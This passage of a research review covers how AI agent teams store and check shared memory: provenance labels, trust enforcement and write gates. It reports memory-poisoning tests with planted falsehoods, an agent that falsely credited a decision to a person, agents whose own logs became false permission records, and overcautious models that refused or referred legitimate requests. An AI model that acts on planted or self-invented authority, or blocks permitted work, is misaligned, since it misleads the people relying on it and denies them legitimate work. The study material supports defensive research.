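A stored entry may also contradict what a model learned in training. Zhao and colleagues recount earlier findings that models sometimes rely on their training and ignore the context, and that they can also readily accept context that is coherent but wrong. Jian Xie and colleagues found the second failure in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024).

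The newer models that Zhao and colleagues tested still sometimes keep an old answer despite a correction, and sometimes apply a correction where it doesn't belong. Zhao and colleagues gave five open models, including Gemma-3-27B and Phi-4, a note with an updated fact. On questions where a model would have given the old answer without the note, it still gave that answer in 5–46% of cases with the note. Llama-3.1-8B did this most often on both sets of questions. On one of the sets, when asked about a different person or thing, the models gave the note's answer in 5–24% of cases where they would otherwise have answered correctly.

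The updates in this experiment were invented, so a model that kept to its training often gave the answer that is true in the real world. The same tendency could protect a team from a false entry, though not from one about a private or recent fact. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that making agents follow correct notes more reliably also makes them follow wrong ones more reliably.

### When no choice is justified

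Some contradictions cannot be resolved from the available entries. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TANGLE, a test built from 541 such contradictions. In each case, a simulated user asks for help without giving the detail that would resolve the contradiction. The user's preference may depend on an unstated situation, their habits may keep changing back and forth, or two sources may disagree with no clear reason to trust one over the other.

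One of the users, a retired accountant, asks for a simple way to track his budget. His assistant's memory records three attempts at detailed tracking, which lasted about three weeks, two weeks and ten days. After each of the first two, he went back to glancing at his bank balance once a week. The most recent attempt used a budget for each spending category, so an assistant that always followed the newest entry would recommend the method he has just dropped. In a good answer, the assistant would point out the pattern, ask what makes detailed tracking a burden and suggest a small trial.

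There is no correct answer to check the responses against, so GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded them. They gave up to four points for each of five things: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for the missing information and staying faithful to the memories. Two people who graded a sample with the same scheme were within one point of each other on 86% of the scores.

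Yang and colleagues first gave five models (GPT-4o, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5) all the relevant memories, so retrieval could not fail. The best model scored below 15 out of 20. The models were better at noticing a conflict than at acting on it, and every model was weakest at asking for the missing information. In cases about changing habits, they averaged about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness but only about 0.7 for asking. They described the user's history accurately and then gave firm advice that ignored it. Adding six memories on the same topic but irrelevant to the conflict lowered the average total slightly, from 13.3 to about 12.6.

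In a second version of the test, memory systems first had to extract the memories from conversations. Letta preserved the whole conflict in 92% of cases, Mem0 in 69%, A-Mem in 47% and MemOS in 46%. Yet MemOS had the highest average accuracy in Tao and colleagues' test, where every question had one right answer. A system can evidently do well on such questions and still lose the evidence that another question has no single right answer. A model that reads from the store then gets one claim, with no sign that the answer is uncertain.

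Yang and colleagues also tried fixed rules that chose the newest memory for changing habits, the majority for preferences that depend on the situation, and the highest-ranked source when sources disagreed. These rules always choose something, so they were bound to do badly on a test where no choice is justified. The majority rule also often lacked a clear majority, since the vote was tied in 28% of its cases and the margin was at most one memory in 72%. Searching the text for opposing words found only 18% of the conflicts.

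Their alternative has the model decide how to respond before it writes anything. It can commit to an answer, give a different answer for each condition, ask a question, verify a claim, postpone the decision or propose a trial that is easy to undo. This made the confidence of all three models tested fit the evidence better. When sources disagreed, Sonnet 5 chose to verify in 74% of cases, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still committed to an answer in 40%, and its overall score barely changed.

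An agent working from a shared store may have no user to ask, and so have fewer of these options. If the entries give limits of 60 and 100, the billing agent could run at 60 until it has checked the documentation. This keeps it within the limit whichever entry is correct, and the only drawback is that it may run slower than necessary.

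## Marking entries by source and certainty

The billing agent has no grounds for preferring either figure if it sees only 60 and 100. It would have grounds if one entry cited the provider's documentation and the other a single test. Agents can easily record the source of an entry, but memory systems often lose it, and agents that see it do not always act on it.

### What a useful record holds

A useful record includes the claim, the writer, the source, the time, the scope (where the claim applies and who may read it) and any parent entries. It also has a status label that shows how firmly the claim is established. The table shows the request-limit note in this form, next to the line the documentation agent took from it.

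| Field | Testing agent's note | Line in the setup guide |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The payment service probably accepts 100 requests per minute | Keep payment traffic under 100 calls a minute |
| Writer | Testing agent | Documentation agent |
| Source | One test, 100 requests accepted, log attached | None of its own |
| Time | Tested 3 March, 14:00:30 to 14:01:30 | Written 5 March |
| Scope | The online shop's account; all agents on the project | The same |
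| Parent entries | None | The testing agent's note |
| Status | Hypothesis | Hypothesis |

The times show the mistake, because the test ran across two clock minutes. The parent link shows that the guide adds no independent support, and anyone who withdraws the note could also follow the link to find the guide.

*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a system that keeps a shorter record for each item *x*:

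π(*x*) = ⟨*o*(*x*), *t*(*x*), ev(*x*)⟩

The origin *o* is a scan, an inference, a document, a dialogue or a manual entry. The creation time *t* never changes, and the pointer *ev* leads back to the original material, through summaries if necessary. The origin alone would have helped here, because it separates what the test returned from what the agent concluded.

Who wrote an entry, whether it is supported and whether it is still current are separate questions. The record identifies the note's writer, but the one badly timed test behind the note is weak support, whatever its date. He and Yu (2026) point out in *Stored Is Not Supported* that a digital signature can prove who wrote an entry but not that the writer was correct. A lack of support doesn't prove a claim false, either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also separate support from influence in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, since a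 false memory can cause an action without supporting anything. The note influenced the invoicing job in this way.

Models have trouble telling which stored value is current, even when they have the relevant details. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, found that models of different sizes relied on outdated stored values almost every time. Adding metadata helped all four models in one comparison, but only the larger ones recovered. All four recovered when the system determined which value was current before the model saw it. Guo and Guo's access logs also indicated that a program applied the rules of precedence more reliably than a model did.

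### How an outdated fact keeps its authority

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) examines what happens when a store keeps a fact but not how certain it is. In an invented conversation, a user mentions that a colleague, Alice, has become an administrator. The conversation moves on, and Alice's access later drops to "viewer", the lowest of four levels. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned such conversations into stored facts. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used those facts to decide whether to grant Alice access to various resources.

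When the conversation included the change, both products recorded it and the agent made no wrong grants. When the change happened elsewhere, both products kept the promotion in all four conversations, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. One of mem0's entries began "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", so a date alone did not prevent the error. The entry did not mention who had reported the promotion or whether anyone had checked it since.

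To find out what the agent was responding to, Kwon gave five models the same false claim in seven wordings, without a memory product in between. The table shows the percentage of requests each model wrongly granted. A model that treats Alice as a real administrator scores 81%, the highest score possible with this mix of requests.

| Wording of the claim | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
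|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "A user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Credited to the "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "A user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models believed confidently worded claims whether the source was missing, weak or invented, and only Haiku became noticeably more careful when the claim came from a user. Confident wording could also make models too strict. When Alice was an administrator but the memory called her a viewer, three models refused every legitimate request in the test. In a second task, about approving expenses, naming a source again made no difference, but hedges worked less well than in the first task. GPT-4o-mini approved just as many over-budget expenses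 when the budget figure was "probably" right.

Some hedges had almost no effect. "Alice is reportedly an admin" scored 81% with four models and 68% with Llama. GPT-4o-mini and Llama never addressed the word "reportedly" in their written reasoning for the 19 access grants that Kwon examined. Sonnet addressed it in 18 of 19, writing that nobody had verified the clearance, but still granted access.

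### Warnings and second sources

A store could leave the claim unchanged and attach a warning. Kwon tried a passive tag, which labeled the entry as recorded earlier and never checked. The table shows how the tag affected the access decisions, in percent. The last column comes from a separate test in which the entry was correct, so the agent had no reason to refer the request to someone else.

| Model | Wrong grants, no tag | Wrong grants, tagged | Correct entries, tagged: requests referred upward |
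|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 18 | 42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 77 | 33 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77 | 71 | 19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77 | 77 | 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77 | 77 | 0 |

The tag had no effect on two models. The two that responded to it most also delayed many requests that they should have granted.

A stronger warning labelled the entry unreliable, with an instruction to refer upward any decision that depended on it. With this warning, none of the five models wrongly granted a request, but they also referred every request when the entry was correct. The agent had no other evidence of Alice's clearance, so following the instruction meant referring every request, and no warning could have helped it tell a correct entry from a wrong one.

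When Kwon let three of the models consult a staff directory as well as the memory, they refused the improper requests, granted the proper ones and referred none upward. They followed the directory even when the memory contained no warning. But the directory was always right, so the experiment does not show what happens when the second source is also out of date, or when its information was copied from the first.

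### Stores that extract facts and stores that keep the original words

Kwon also compared mem0 and LangMem with a store that saved each message word for word. With the "unverified" tag in place, the agent wrongly granted 38% of requests with mem0, 37% with LangMem and 17% with the word-for-word store, averaged over the five models. Without the tag, the word-for-word store helped only Sonnet, which made no wrong grants. The other four models still wrongly granted 72% of requests.

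Kwon attributes the difference to lost hedges, but the messages in this comparison were casual, unhedged remarks such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday". The two products removed the speaker and the informal setting. Sonnet must have reacted to one of these, which suggests that the source of a claim can affect how a model treats it after all.

A smaller test of Zep, a store that keeps dated facts in a graph, gives better evidence that hedges are lost. Zep recorded rumours as plain facts for 11 of 12 invented people, but it never did so with a claim marked "probably". When Kwon instructed the extracting model to keep any doubt or attribution, wrong grants based on rumours fell from 45% to 10%. Agents still acted on confident statements, which the instruction left unchanged.

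All these scenarios are artificial, and some of the tests used only a few conversations. They show how losing the record of a claim's source or uncertainty can mislead an agent, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Giving doubt its own field

Labelled fields may preserve doubt about a claim better than wording inside a sentence. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two forms, one with the source and certainty in labelled fields after the claim and the other with the same information in brackets. A model then condensed eight notes, including the test claim, into a total of 25 or 12 words. A reader that saw only the result judged whether the claim was still there and whether it was still marked as uncertain.

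Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 30% of cases with fields and 14% with brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56% and 41%. The gap for Haiku was nearly the same on 60 new claims, for which Kwon had published a prediction in advance. Under the 25-word limit, Haiku stated 28% of the bracketed claims as plain fact, compared with 11% of those with fields. The benefit was small when the model could use more words, and repeated summarizing could still gradually remove the fields.

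Full sentences ("This came from sales. It is unconfirmed.") preserved uncertainty about as well as labels did, while padding the bracketed labels with extra words did not help. But a program can check fields without interpreting prose. Kwon's checker rejects a record marked "asserted" if the original was hedged, and a record with an empty source field if the original named a speaker.

The format worked worst when sources disagreed. In one example, the sales team said the Helsinki office was responsible for a client, but the account plan listed Berlin. The format had only one source field, so the writer had to fit both sources into one phrase. The contradictory request limits would cause the same problem, so a shared store needs to allow several sources per claim.

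Many memory systems lose an entry's source before any agent reads the entry. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) calls this their sharpest systematic failure. On questions about where information came from, Graphiti scored 41.9% and Mem0 17.7%, far below the same reading model's score with clean evidence. The more a system compressed its memories, the more often they lacked the source.

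Even a stored source does nothing if the software never reads it. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) reports such a fault in its designers' own product, which was supposed to take trust into account when forgetting facts:

λ_eff = λ(1 + κ(1 − τ))

Here λ is the normal rate, τ is the trust in a fact's author and κ sets how much trust matters. If the software cannot find an author, it sets τ to 1, and the formula reduces to λ. The software looked for authors in the wrong database table, so this happened for every fact. A neighbouring table had authors for about 70% of the facts, but most authors were listed as unreadable codes, and only 106 of the table's 4,340 rows named anyone recognisable.

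### Labels that software enforces

Current models follow labels more than Kwon's did, but not uniformly. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested six of them as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions. The assistant learned some details about companies, such as payment accounts, from its user and others from outside documents, many of which contained planted falsehoods. In one version, software labelled entries from the user as trusted and entries from documents as untrusted, but the model could ignore the labels. In another, the software also enforced the labels by preventing an untrusted entry from triggering a payment or a message until the user had confirmed the entry.

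The second column of the table shows how often a model acted on an untrusted entry when it could see the labels and had no better information. The other columns show the percentage of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user, in runs without planted falsehoods.

| Model | Acted on untrusted entry | No labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
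| Llama 4 Maverick | 347 of 349 | 100 | 93 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 145 of 214 | 98 | 90 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 of 196 | 95 | 82 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 275 | 100 | 75 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 197 | 100 | 70 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 94 | 89 | 75 | 86 |

When a trusted and an untrusted entry were both available and a model used one of them, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. Labels alone also held the success rate of planted falsehoods to 1% or less for four models, but the rate was 15% for Terra and 67% for Llama. Enforcement reduced it to zero for five models and 5% for Llama. Llama's remaining failures came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten.

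Enforcement required the same number of exchanges with the user for every model, one for each useful fact from outside. There were 15 such facts and 105 requests, so 14% of requests involved the user. After each exchange, the software stored the fact as the user's own statement, and the assistant could use it freely.

Showing the labels without enforcing them created more problems for the careful models. In that version, the system could merge the user's answer with an untrusted entry on the same subject, which made the result untrusted, so the assistant had to ask again. Of Sonnet's 130 exchanges with the user, 55 concerned something the user had already told it. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate solved this. Motwani cites a more extreme result from *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), in which giving each merged memory the most restrictive label among its sources cut task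 success to about 5%.

Motwani's simulated user always answered at once and knew the right answer. A team of agents working overnight may have nobody to ask, and would then need another way to confirm an entry, such as checking the provider's documentation in the request-limit example.

### Typed claims and the Veracium rule

He and Yu propose more detailed types. Observed events and attributed reports must rest on a recorded observation or an authenticated message. Interpretations and recorded beliefs must keep links to the items they are based on. Hypotheses, unchecked search results and statements a model produced from its training count as unverified. An item never changes type. Software can only create a new item that links to its parents, and the new item cannot be an observation or a report if any parent is unverified. The log of the payment test could be an observed event, but the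 limit of 100 that an agent inferred from it could not, however many agents repeated it.

The links also let the software decide whether two items support each other independently. If *R*ᵤ and *R*ᵥ are the sets of accepted original sources from which items *u* and *v* descend, the items are independent only if

*R*ᵤ ≠ ∅, *R*ᵥ ≠ ∅ and *R*ᵤ ∩ *R*ᵥ = ∅

The two entries must each have at least one accepted source and share none. The testing agent's note and the setup guide do not meet this requirement because both come from the same log.

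Before an agent sends an answer, the software splits it into claims and looks each one up. It marks each claim as supported, unknown or unavailable, and separately flags conflicting, outdated or restricted evidence. It then releases the claim, qualifies it or blocks it. These checks cover statements about the agent, its user and the people they deal with, such as "You asked me to share this." They do not cover general facts, so they would apply to "Our test found a limit of 100" but not to "The limit is 100."

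He and Yu tested the rules on 24 cases they wrote by hand. In 19 of them, the agent's statement should not have gone out unchanged. A rule that accepted anything in the store released all 19, and one that checked only source tags released 18. The typed rules blocked 17 and qualified the other two, which involved conflicting evidence. All three released the five statements that had proper support.

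The test did not use a language model. The cases supplied each claim and its original sources in structured form, so the software did not have to find claims in ordinary prose or trace where they came from. The result shows that the program follows its rules, and that source tags alone miss problems such as expired permissions and repeated evidence. How well the design would work with a real agent is still unknown.

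*Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) describes Veracium, an open-source memory library that stores an outsider's statement as a claim with that person as its source, for example "The supplier says the account has changed." The agent may mention a claim that has only third-party support as unverified, but must not assert it as fact. An item that combines several sources gets the trust level of the least trusted one.

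Most of the evidence comes from an earlier graph store that kept outsiders' claims in the same form. Spencer created chats and emails for 14 fictional users and planted one false claim for each, such as a nonexistent debt. The agent then answered a question about each claim three times. With the graph store, it never asserted the false claim. With each of two stores that rewrote information as plain statements, it asserted the claim for two of the 14 users. It also made no such errors when it read the full original messages, so the benefit probably came from keeping the source visible rather than from the graph itself.

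A difference of two users could easily be chance, and a perfect score on 14 questions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 19%. In a smaller test with six deceptive emails, an agent using the graph store asserted none of the claims, while one using a store of plain statements asserted three. Spencer notes that marking a claim "unconfirmed" did not stop an agent from asserting it.

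Spencer tested Veracium itself by replaying 200 public conversations with false material added to 15% of the users' messages. Automated checks found no leaks, but Spencer describes this as an internal smoke test, not an evaluation of the product. The rule can also suppress true information. While preparing the questions, Spencer discarded five of 220 because a model that could read everything refused to state facts that came only from someone else's email. The rule also would not have stopped the request-limit error, because that error came from the team's own test rather than from an outsider.

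### When the source itself is false

All these designs depend on a correct source field, and the entry that wrongly attributed a decision to Ward had a false source. When he stopped an agent that was following the entry, it could not trace where the entry had come from, because the agent that wrote it had credited Ward but not itself. Ward reports that this has happened several times. No alert caught the error, and he is building the system so that he no longer has to read along. He still wants agents to record his real decisions so that they don't have to ask again.

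An entry with a false source can do more damage than one with no source. Under Motwani's rules, for example, a value from the user outranks any other, so a decision wrongly credited to the user would override a correct entry. All five of Kwon's models acted on false claims that were falsely attributed to the IT department, human resources, a security audit or the system of record.

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) reproduced something close to Ward's experience in an experiment. The system added the agent's own log lines to its history for three rounds, and a model turned that history into memories. The resulting memories included 171 records of permissions whose only evidence was the agent's own log. A control version with neutral text in place of the log lines produced four such records. Many of the misread lines recorded that the agent had declined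 a request or passed it to someone else.

The false permissions raised the rate of unauthorised actions by less than three percentage points. They had a larger effect on legitimate actions, which fell 14.3 points below the control by the third round. In the cybersecurity tasks, where this drop was largest, the final memories also contained fewer of the permissions that people had actually given. Adding the log lines only once had no effect.

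The most direct protection is to have software fill in the source field, so that an agent cannot credit a decision to someone by writing their name. Motwani's system assigns its labels this way. The design by He and Yu accepts a report from a user only if an authenticated message from that user backs it, and the line about Ward had none. An agent can still read too much into a real message. If Ward had written "Let's try it this way for now," an agent could link to that message and record "Ward decided to do it this way." A later agent would have to open the message to see that he had not settled the matter.

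## Checking claims before they are written

Agents rarely check the evidence behind an entry once it is in shared memory. A write gate checks that evidence before any other agent can read the claim. Most of the gates researchers have tested either let many false claims through or reject many true ones.

### How a write gate works

An agent proposes a claim, such as "Payment service limit: 100 requests per minute", with its evidence, here the log of one test. The gate may look up further evidence, such as related entries or the original conversation. It then checks the claim and admits it, rejects it, holds it where other agents cannot use it, or requires more evidence. A gate that required the provider's documentation would have caught the request-limit error.

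Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* similarly recommends that developers compare an output with its source text before saving it and have a second model judge important outputs. It warns against relying on the stated confidence of the model that wrote the output, because models sound confident even about facts they have made up.

Gates differ mainly in the test they apply.

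| Test | How it works | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | A model scores the claim several times | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| Source text | A model checks whether the cited text supports the claim | Errors in the source, and true facts combined into a false claim |
| Votes | The gate counts agents or sources that agree | Copies and shared mistakes |
| Judging model | A model reads the claim and evidence and decides | Plausible claims that the model does not question |
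| Source type | The gate accepts only certain sources, such as official records | False claims from an official source, or wrongly labelled as official |
| Outside test | The gate uses the result of an action, such as a software test | Lucky successes and badly designed tests |
| Fit with the store | The gate compares the claim with existing entries | Errors that agree with those entries |

The request-limit note could pass several of these checks. It might well pass a check against the source text, because the log does show 100 accepted requests. To catch the error, a judging model would have to notice that the test ran across two clock minutes. The error originally came from an outside test.

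Studies measure a gate's mistakes in two ways. Some report the percentage of false claims that the gate admits. Others report the percentage of admitted claims that are false, which also depends on how many of the proposed claims were false.

### Asking a model whether the evidence supports the claim

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, have a model rate *K* times, from 0 to 1, how strongly a text supports a claim. The gate admits the claim if the average score is at least τ:

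(1/*K*) ∑ₖ *s*ₖ ≥ τ

They recommend *K* = 5 and τ = 0.7. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 average 0.76, so the gate would admit the claim.

Half of the facts proposed in the tests were false. On short invented texts, only 1.2% of the facts that the gate admitted with Qwen2.5-32B were false. On two sets of real conversations with planted errors, the shares were 34.1% and 36.7%. The gate admitted 15 of the 50 false facts in one set and 22 of the 41 in the other, even though the researchers had already put the correct version of every fact in the memory it consulted.

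The gate also rejected 42% of the correct facts in the set of 50. Many of these were only implied in the conversation or spread over many messages, and the gate required explicit support. Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B did better on this set, with a false share of about 19%, but they still rejected 40% and 32% of the correct facts.

On the invented texts, asking the same model for ten ratings instead of one raised the share of admitted facts that were correct by at most about two percentage points. Zhang and Li acknowledge that consistency is only a proxy for correctness. Five ratings took about a third of a second per fact. A faster version, which reads the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" in one step, took less than a tenth of that time but did worse on real conversations.

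*Memory Is a Derivation* reports a test on 391 memories that programs had written from conversations, with no planted errors. The conversations did not support 78 of them. One unsupported memory was that a woman was building a sports academy with help from her social network. In the conversation, she only hoped to found one, and a separate passage described her network as supportive in general.

Three models acted as gates. In one version, they saw only the passages that the writer had cited. In a second, they also saw other passages from earlier in the conversation. In a third, they also checked each part of the memory and the relations between the parts. The table gives the percentage of memories they admitted.

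| Model | Evidence | Unsupported memories admitted | Supported memories admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Citations only | 84.6 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Wider history | 80.8 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | Wider history, parts checked | 76.9 | 90.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Citations only | 66.7 | 83.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Wider history | 76.9 | 97.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Wider history, parts checked | 59.0 | 93.9 |
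| Llama-3.3-70B | Citations only | 83.3 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Wider history | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Wider history, parts checked | 88.5 | 97.4 |

The best result in the table is modest. Gemma with the fullest check kept out 32 of the 78 unsupported memories and lost 19 of the 313 supported ones, which reduced the unsupported share of the store from 20% to about 14%. Llama with the same check kept out only nine unsupported memories and lost eight supported ones.

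The wider history matters because writers often cite only part of their evidence. A search of earlier passages found support for about 60% of the memories whose citations seemed insufficient. But the extra passages can make a false combination of details look plausible, and two of the three models admitted more unsupported memories when given those passages. In a separate test, the researchers scattered the plausible parts of each false memory across the conversation, and Qwen caught only about one false memory in ten.

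Longer checklists can also make a gate refuse good memories. The researchers took supported memories and asked the models to check four more statements, all true. The share of memories admitted fell from 93.3% to 2.6% with Gemma and from 97.4% to 35.5% with Llama, but hardly changed with Qwen.

### Eight policies in a team of six agents

Those tests covered one claim at a time. In a team, an admitted claim can also influence what agents propose next. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* measures this with the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, released in September 2026. In each of six rounds, six agents read the current store and any documents they have received, then propose claims, which a gate admits or rejects. At the end, a model that has seen none of the documents answers a question from the store alone.

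All the facts are invented. In one scenario, an agent reads that a county board appointed Petra Kyle its head, while another agent reads that it appointed Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a third agent receives an official record naming Kyle.

The researchers ran 100 scenarios with each of four model families: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. They compared eight policies:

- Share nothing.
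- Share everything.
- Majority vote, which in practice admits a claim if a cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it.
- A judging model from the same family as the agents.
- A source-type gate, which admits claims backed by a recent authoritative source and not contradicted.
- A two-source rule, which requires two sources whose wording differs enough that they do not look like copies.
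- DEPEN, an older method that infers copying from patterns of agreement.
- A rule that sends every claim with related sources to review.

The last three made identical decisions with the three smaller models and similar ones with Claude, so the table shows only the two-source rule. It gives percentage ranges across the four model families. The percentage of right answers is out of the scenarios that contained a true answer.

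| Policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share everything | 100 | 100 | 32–47 | 65–77 |
| Majority vote | 11–100 | 10–96 | 34–45 | 62–77 |
| Judging model | 33–100 | 32–100 | 19–45 | 40–78 |
| Source-type gate | 12–16 | 13–48 | 6–9 | 58–65 |
| Two-source rule | 12–31 | 5–13 | 11–18 | 17 |

The source-type gate did best. It reduced wrong answers to 6–9% and still led to the right answer in about 60% of the scenarios that had one. The rate of right answers depended on the documents available. It was 90% in two types of scenario and zero in a third, where the gate admitted nothing.

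The two-source rule rejected at least 87% of the true claims. In the 60 basic scenarios for each family, it admitted no claims, true or false. This is probably because the rule counts only the sources cited in a single proposal, and most agents had only one source to cite.

A gate that refuses most false claims does not help much if agents keep proposing them. Llama's agents proposed 604 false claims under majority vote, and the gate refused 89% of them. Because a single admitted copy of a false claim is enough to mislead a reader, the final answers were still wrong in 45% of scenarios, compared with 47% when the team shared everything.

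The judging models were poor at telling true claims from false ones. Qwen admitted every claim, and Gemma nearly every one. Llama refused about two-thirds of the false claims and Claude about half, but both refused true claims at least as often. Even so, Llama's judge reduced wrong answers from 47% to 22% and raised right answers from 68% to 78%, probably because agents proposed the same true facts repeatedly, so a fact could still enter the store after the judge had refused it.

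The benchmark also has a version that runs no agents and uses mainly public fact-checking data. It has 400 test cases, and a fixed rule requiring two independent sources determines the correct decision for each. As a judge, Claude Opus 5 admitted 7.7% of the claims it should have held back, compared with 23–29% for the smaller models. But it also held back so many good claims that its overall accuracy was 41%, the lowest of the four judges. Two simple statistical models trained on similar cases were about 65% accurate, and the best hand-written rule was 37% accurate. Gates could therefore make better use of the available evidence, although the statistical models had learned from the benchmark's own definition of a correct decision.

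### When copies are reworded or carry an official label

In some scenarios, one agent received a false claim and a copy of it at the same time. The copy repeated the claim word for word, reworded it, or reworded it and carried the label of an official register. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were wrong.

| Policy | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy with official label |
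|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| Majority vote | 88 | 85 | 78 |
| Judging model | 63 | 67 | 73 |
| Two-source rule | 0 | 68 | 75 |
| Source-type gate | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Two-source rule, copies grouped by meaning | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Two-source rule with perfect knowledge of copying | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two-source rule compares wording, so it stopped exact copies but not reworded ones. The source-type gate failed once the false claim carried an official label. A version of the two-source rule that groups sources by meaning caught most of the reworded copies. The researchers tested this version and the one with perfect knowledge only with Qwen and Claude.

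For the version with perfect knowledge, the researchers specified which sources were copies, information no real gate would have. The gate rejected every copy, but it also rejected true claims whose only second source was a copy. It admitted 95% of false claims made by two independent sources and 90% of true claims with independent support. Each percentage comes from 20 scenarios, so the difference between them means little, but the gate clearly could not distinguish true claims from false ones.

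A real gate would need a source of information about copying, and agents are not a reliable one. They were told to declare any stored entry that a claim relied on, but most of the false claims from Llama's agents were restatements that cited no source.

A gate based on source quality works well when good sources are usually right. In *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, Zahn and Chana (2026) tested a gate that scores claims mainly by their source's reputation. They gave it 10 correct facts from reputable sources and 40 false or misleading ones from poor sources, and it admitted all 10 correct facts and two to four of the others. The accuracy of a model answering from the store rose from 13.3% to 100%. The test was small, however, and its design made reputation an excellent guide to truth. In the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, 70% of the answers were wrong when reputation was not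 a reliable guide.

### What readers did with the admitted claims

When the store held one false entry and no true one, readers repeated the false claim in 97–99% of 553 tests. The instructions encouraged this by describing the entries as vetted and telling the model to use nothing else. Agents that can check another source may do better, as they did with the staff directory in Kwon's experiments.

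Readers did much better when memory held a true entry beside the false one. In 160 such tests, they gave only the false answer 15% of the time and gave both answers in 46 tests. Counting both kinds of response, the false answer appeared in 16% of tests with Claude and 60% with Qwen. In a small group of 24 tests with one true entry and at least three false ones, readers gave only the false answer 42% of the time. All these tests came from scenarios in which an official document confirmed the truth, so a true entry without such backing might help less.

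Two existing safeguards did little to stop false claims. Mem0 merges similar entries as it saves them, and it combined as many as 86% of the admitted claims with existing entries. But the share of scenarios that ended with a false claim in the store hardly changed, because Mem0 mostly merged new false claims into old ones. A-MemGuard checks a claim against its cited sources and the five closest entries. It refused none or almost none of the false claims in three families, and 18% in the fourth. With Claude's agents, it refused about a third of the true claims. It refused none of the false ones, because each came with a supporting document.

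To test whether false claims came from agents repeating one another, the researchers stopped the agents from reading the store in the 60 basic scenarios. The final reader could still use it, and the gate admitted everything. Claude's agents then made 2.2 proposals per scenario instead of 8.3, but the number of false entries fell only from 28 to 27 with Claude and stayed at 33 with Qwen. The share of wrong answers fell from 27% to 23% with Claude and from 30% to 25% with Qwen.

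The false claims therefore came almost entirely from the documents, while reading the store made Claude's agents add much more agreement. This extra agreement might mislead a gate that counts supporters, but the researchers tested this only under the policy that admits everything. Six rounds may also be too few for errors to build up through repetition. None of the policies removed entries, so all 1,695 false entries in the benchmark stayed uncorrected.

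### Sending doubtful claims to people

The rule that sends related claims to review comes from *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026). The paper's full method, GovMem, collects similar observations into one proposed memory and estimates how many of them are independent. It then searches for evidence against the memory, checks where the memory applies, and either stores it, rejects it or sends it to a person.

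Qi and colleagues measure false promotion, the share of automatically stored memories that should not have been stored. In tests on generated data, the false promotion rate was 59.7% when the system stored whatever agents repeated. GovMem reduced it to 4.0%, automatically stored 96% of the good memories, and sent about 15% of all proposals to review. But the generated errors had the features that GovMem checks for, such as copied sources and outdated claims.

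Results were less clear on 120 proposed memories from the researchers' own project, 67 of which people had labelled safe to store. The figures in the table are percentages.

| Method | False promotion | Good memories stored automatically | Proposals sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything repeated | 44.2 | 100 | 0 |
| Check source and scope | 37.1 | 98.5 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7 | 97.0 | 37.5 |
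| Review everything with related sources | 3.3 | 88.1 | 49.2 |
| GovMem | 3.2 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

GovMem stored one bad memory, while GPT-5.5 stored seven. But GovMem would require people to review 83 proposals, compared with 45 for GPT-5.5, and would store only 30 of the 67 good memories without review, compared with 65. Reviewing every proposal with related sources kept false promotion almost as low with much less work, so GovMem's additional steps brought little benefit here.

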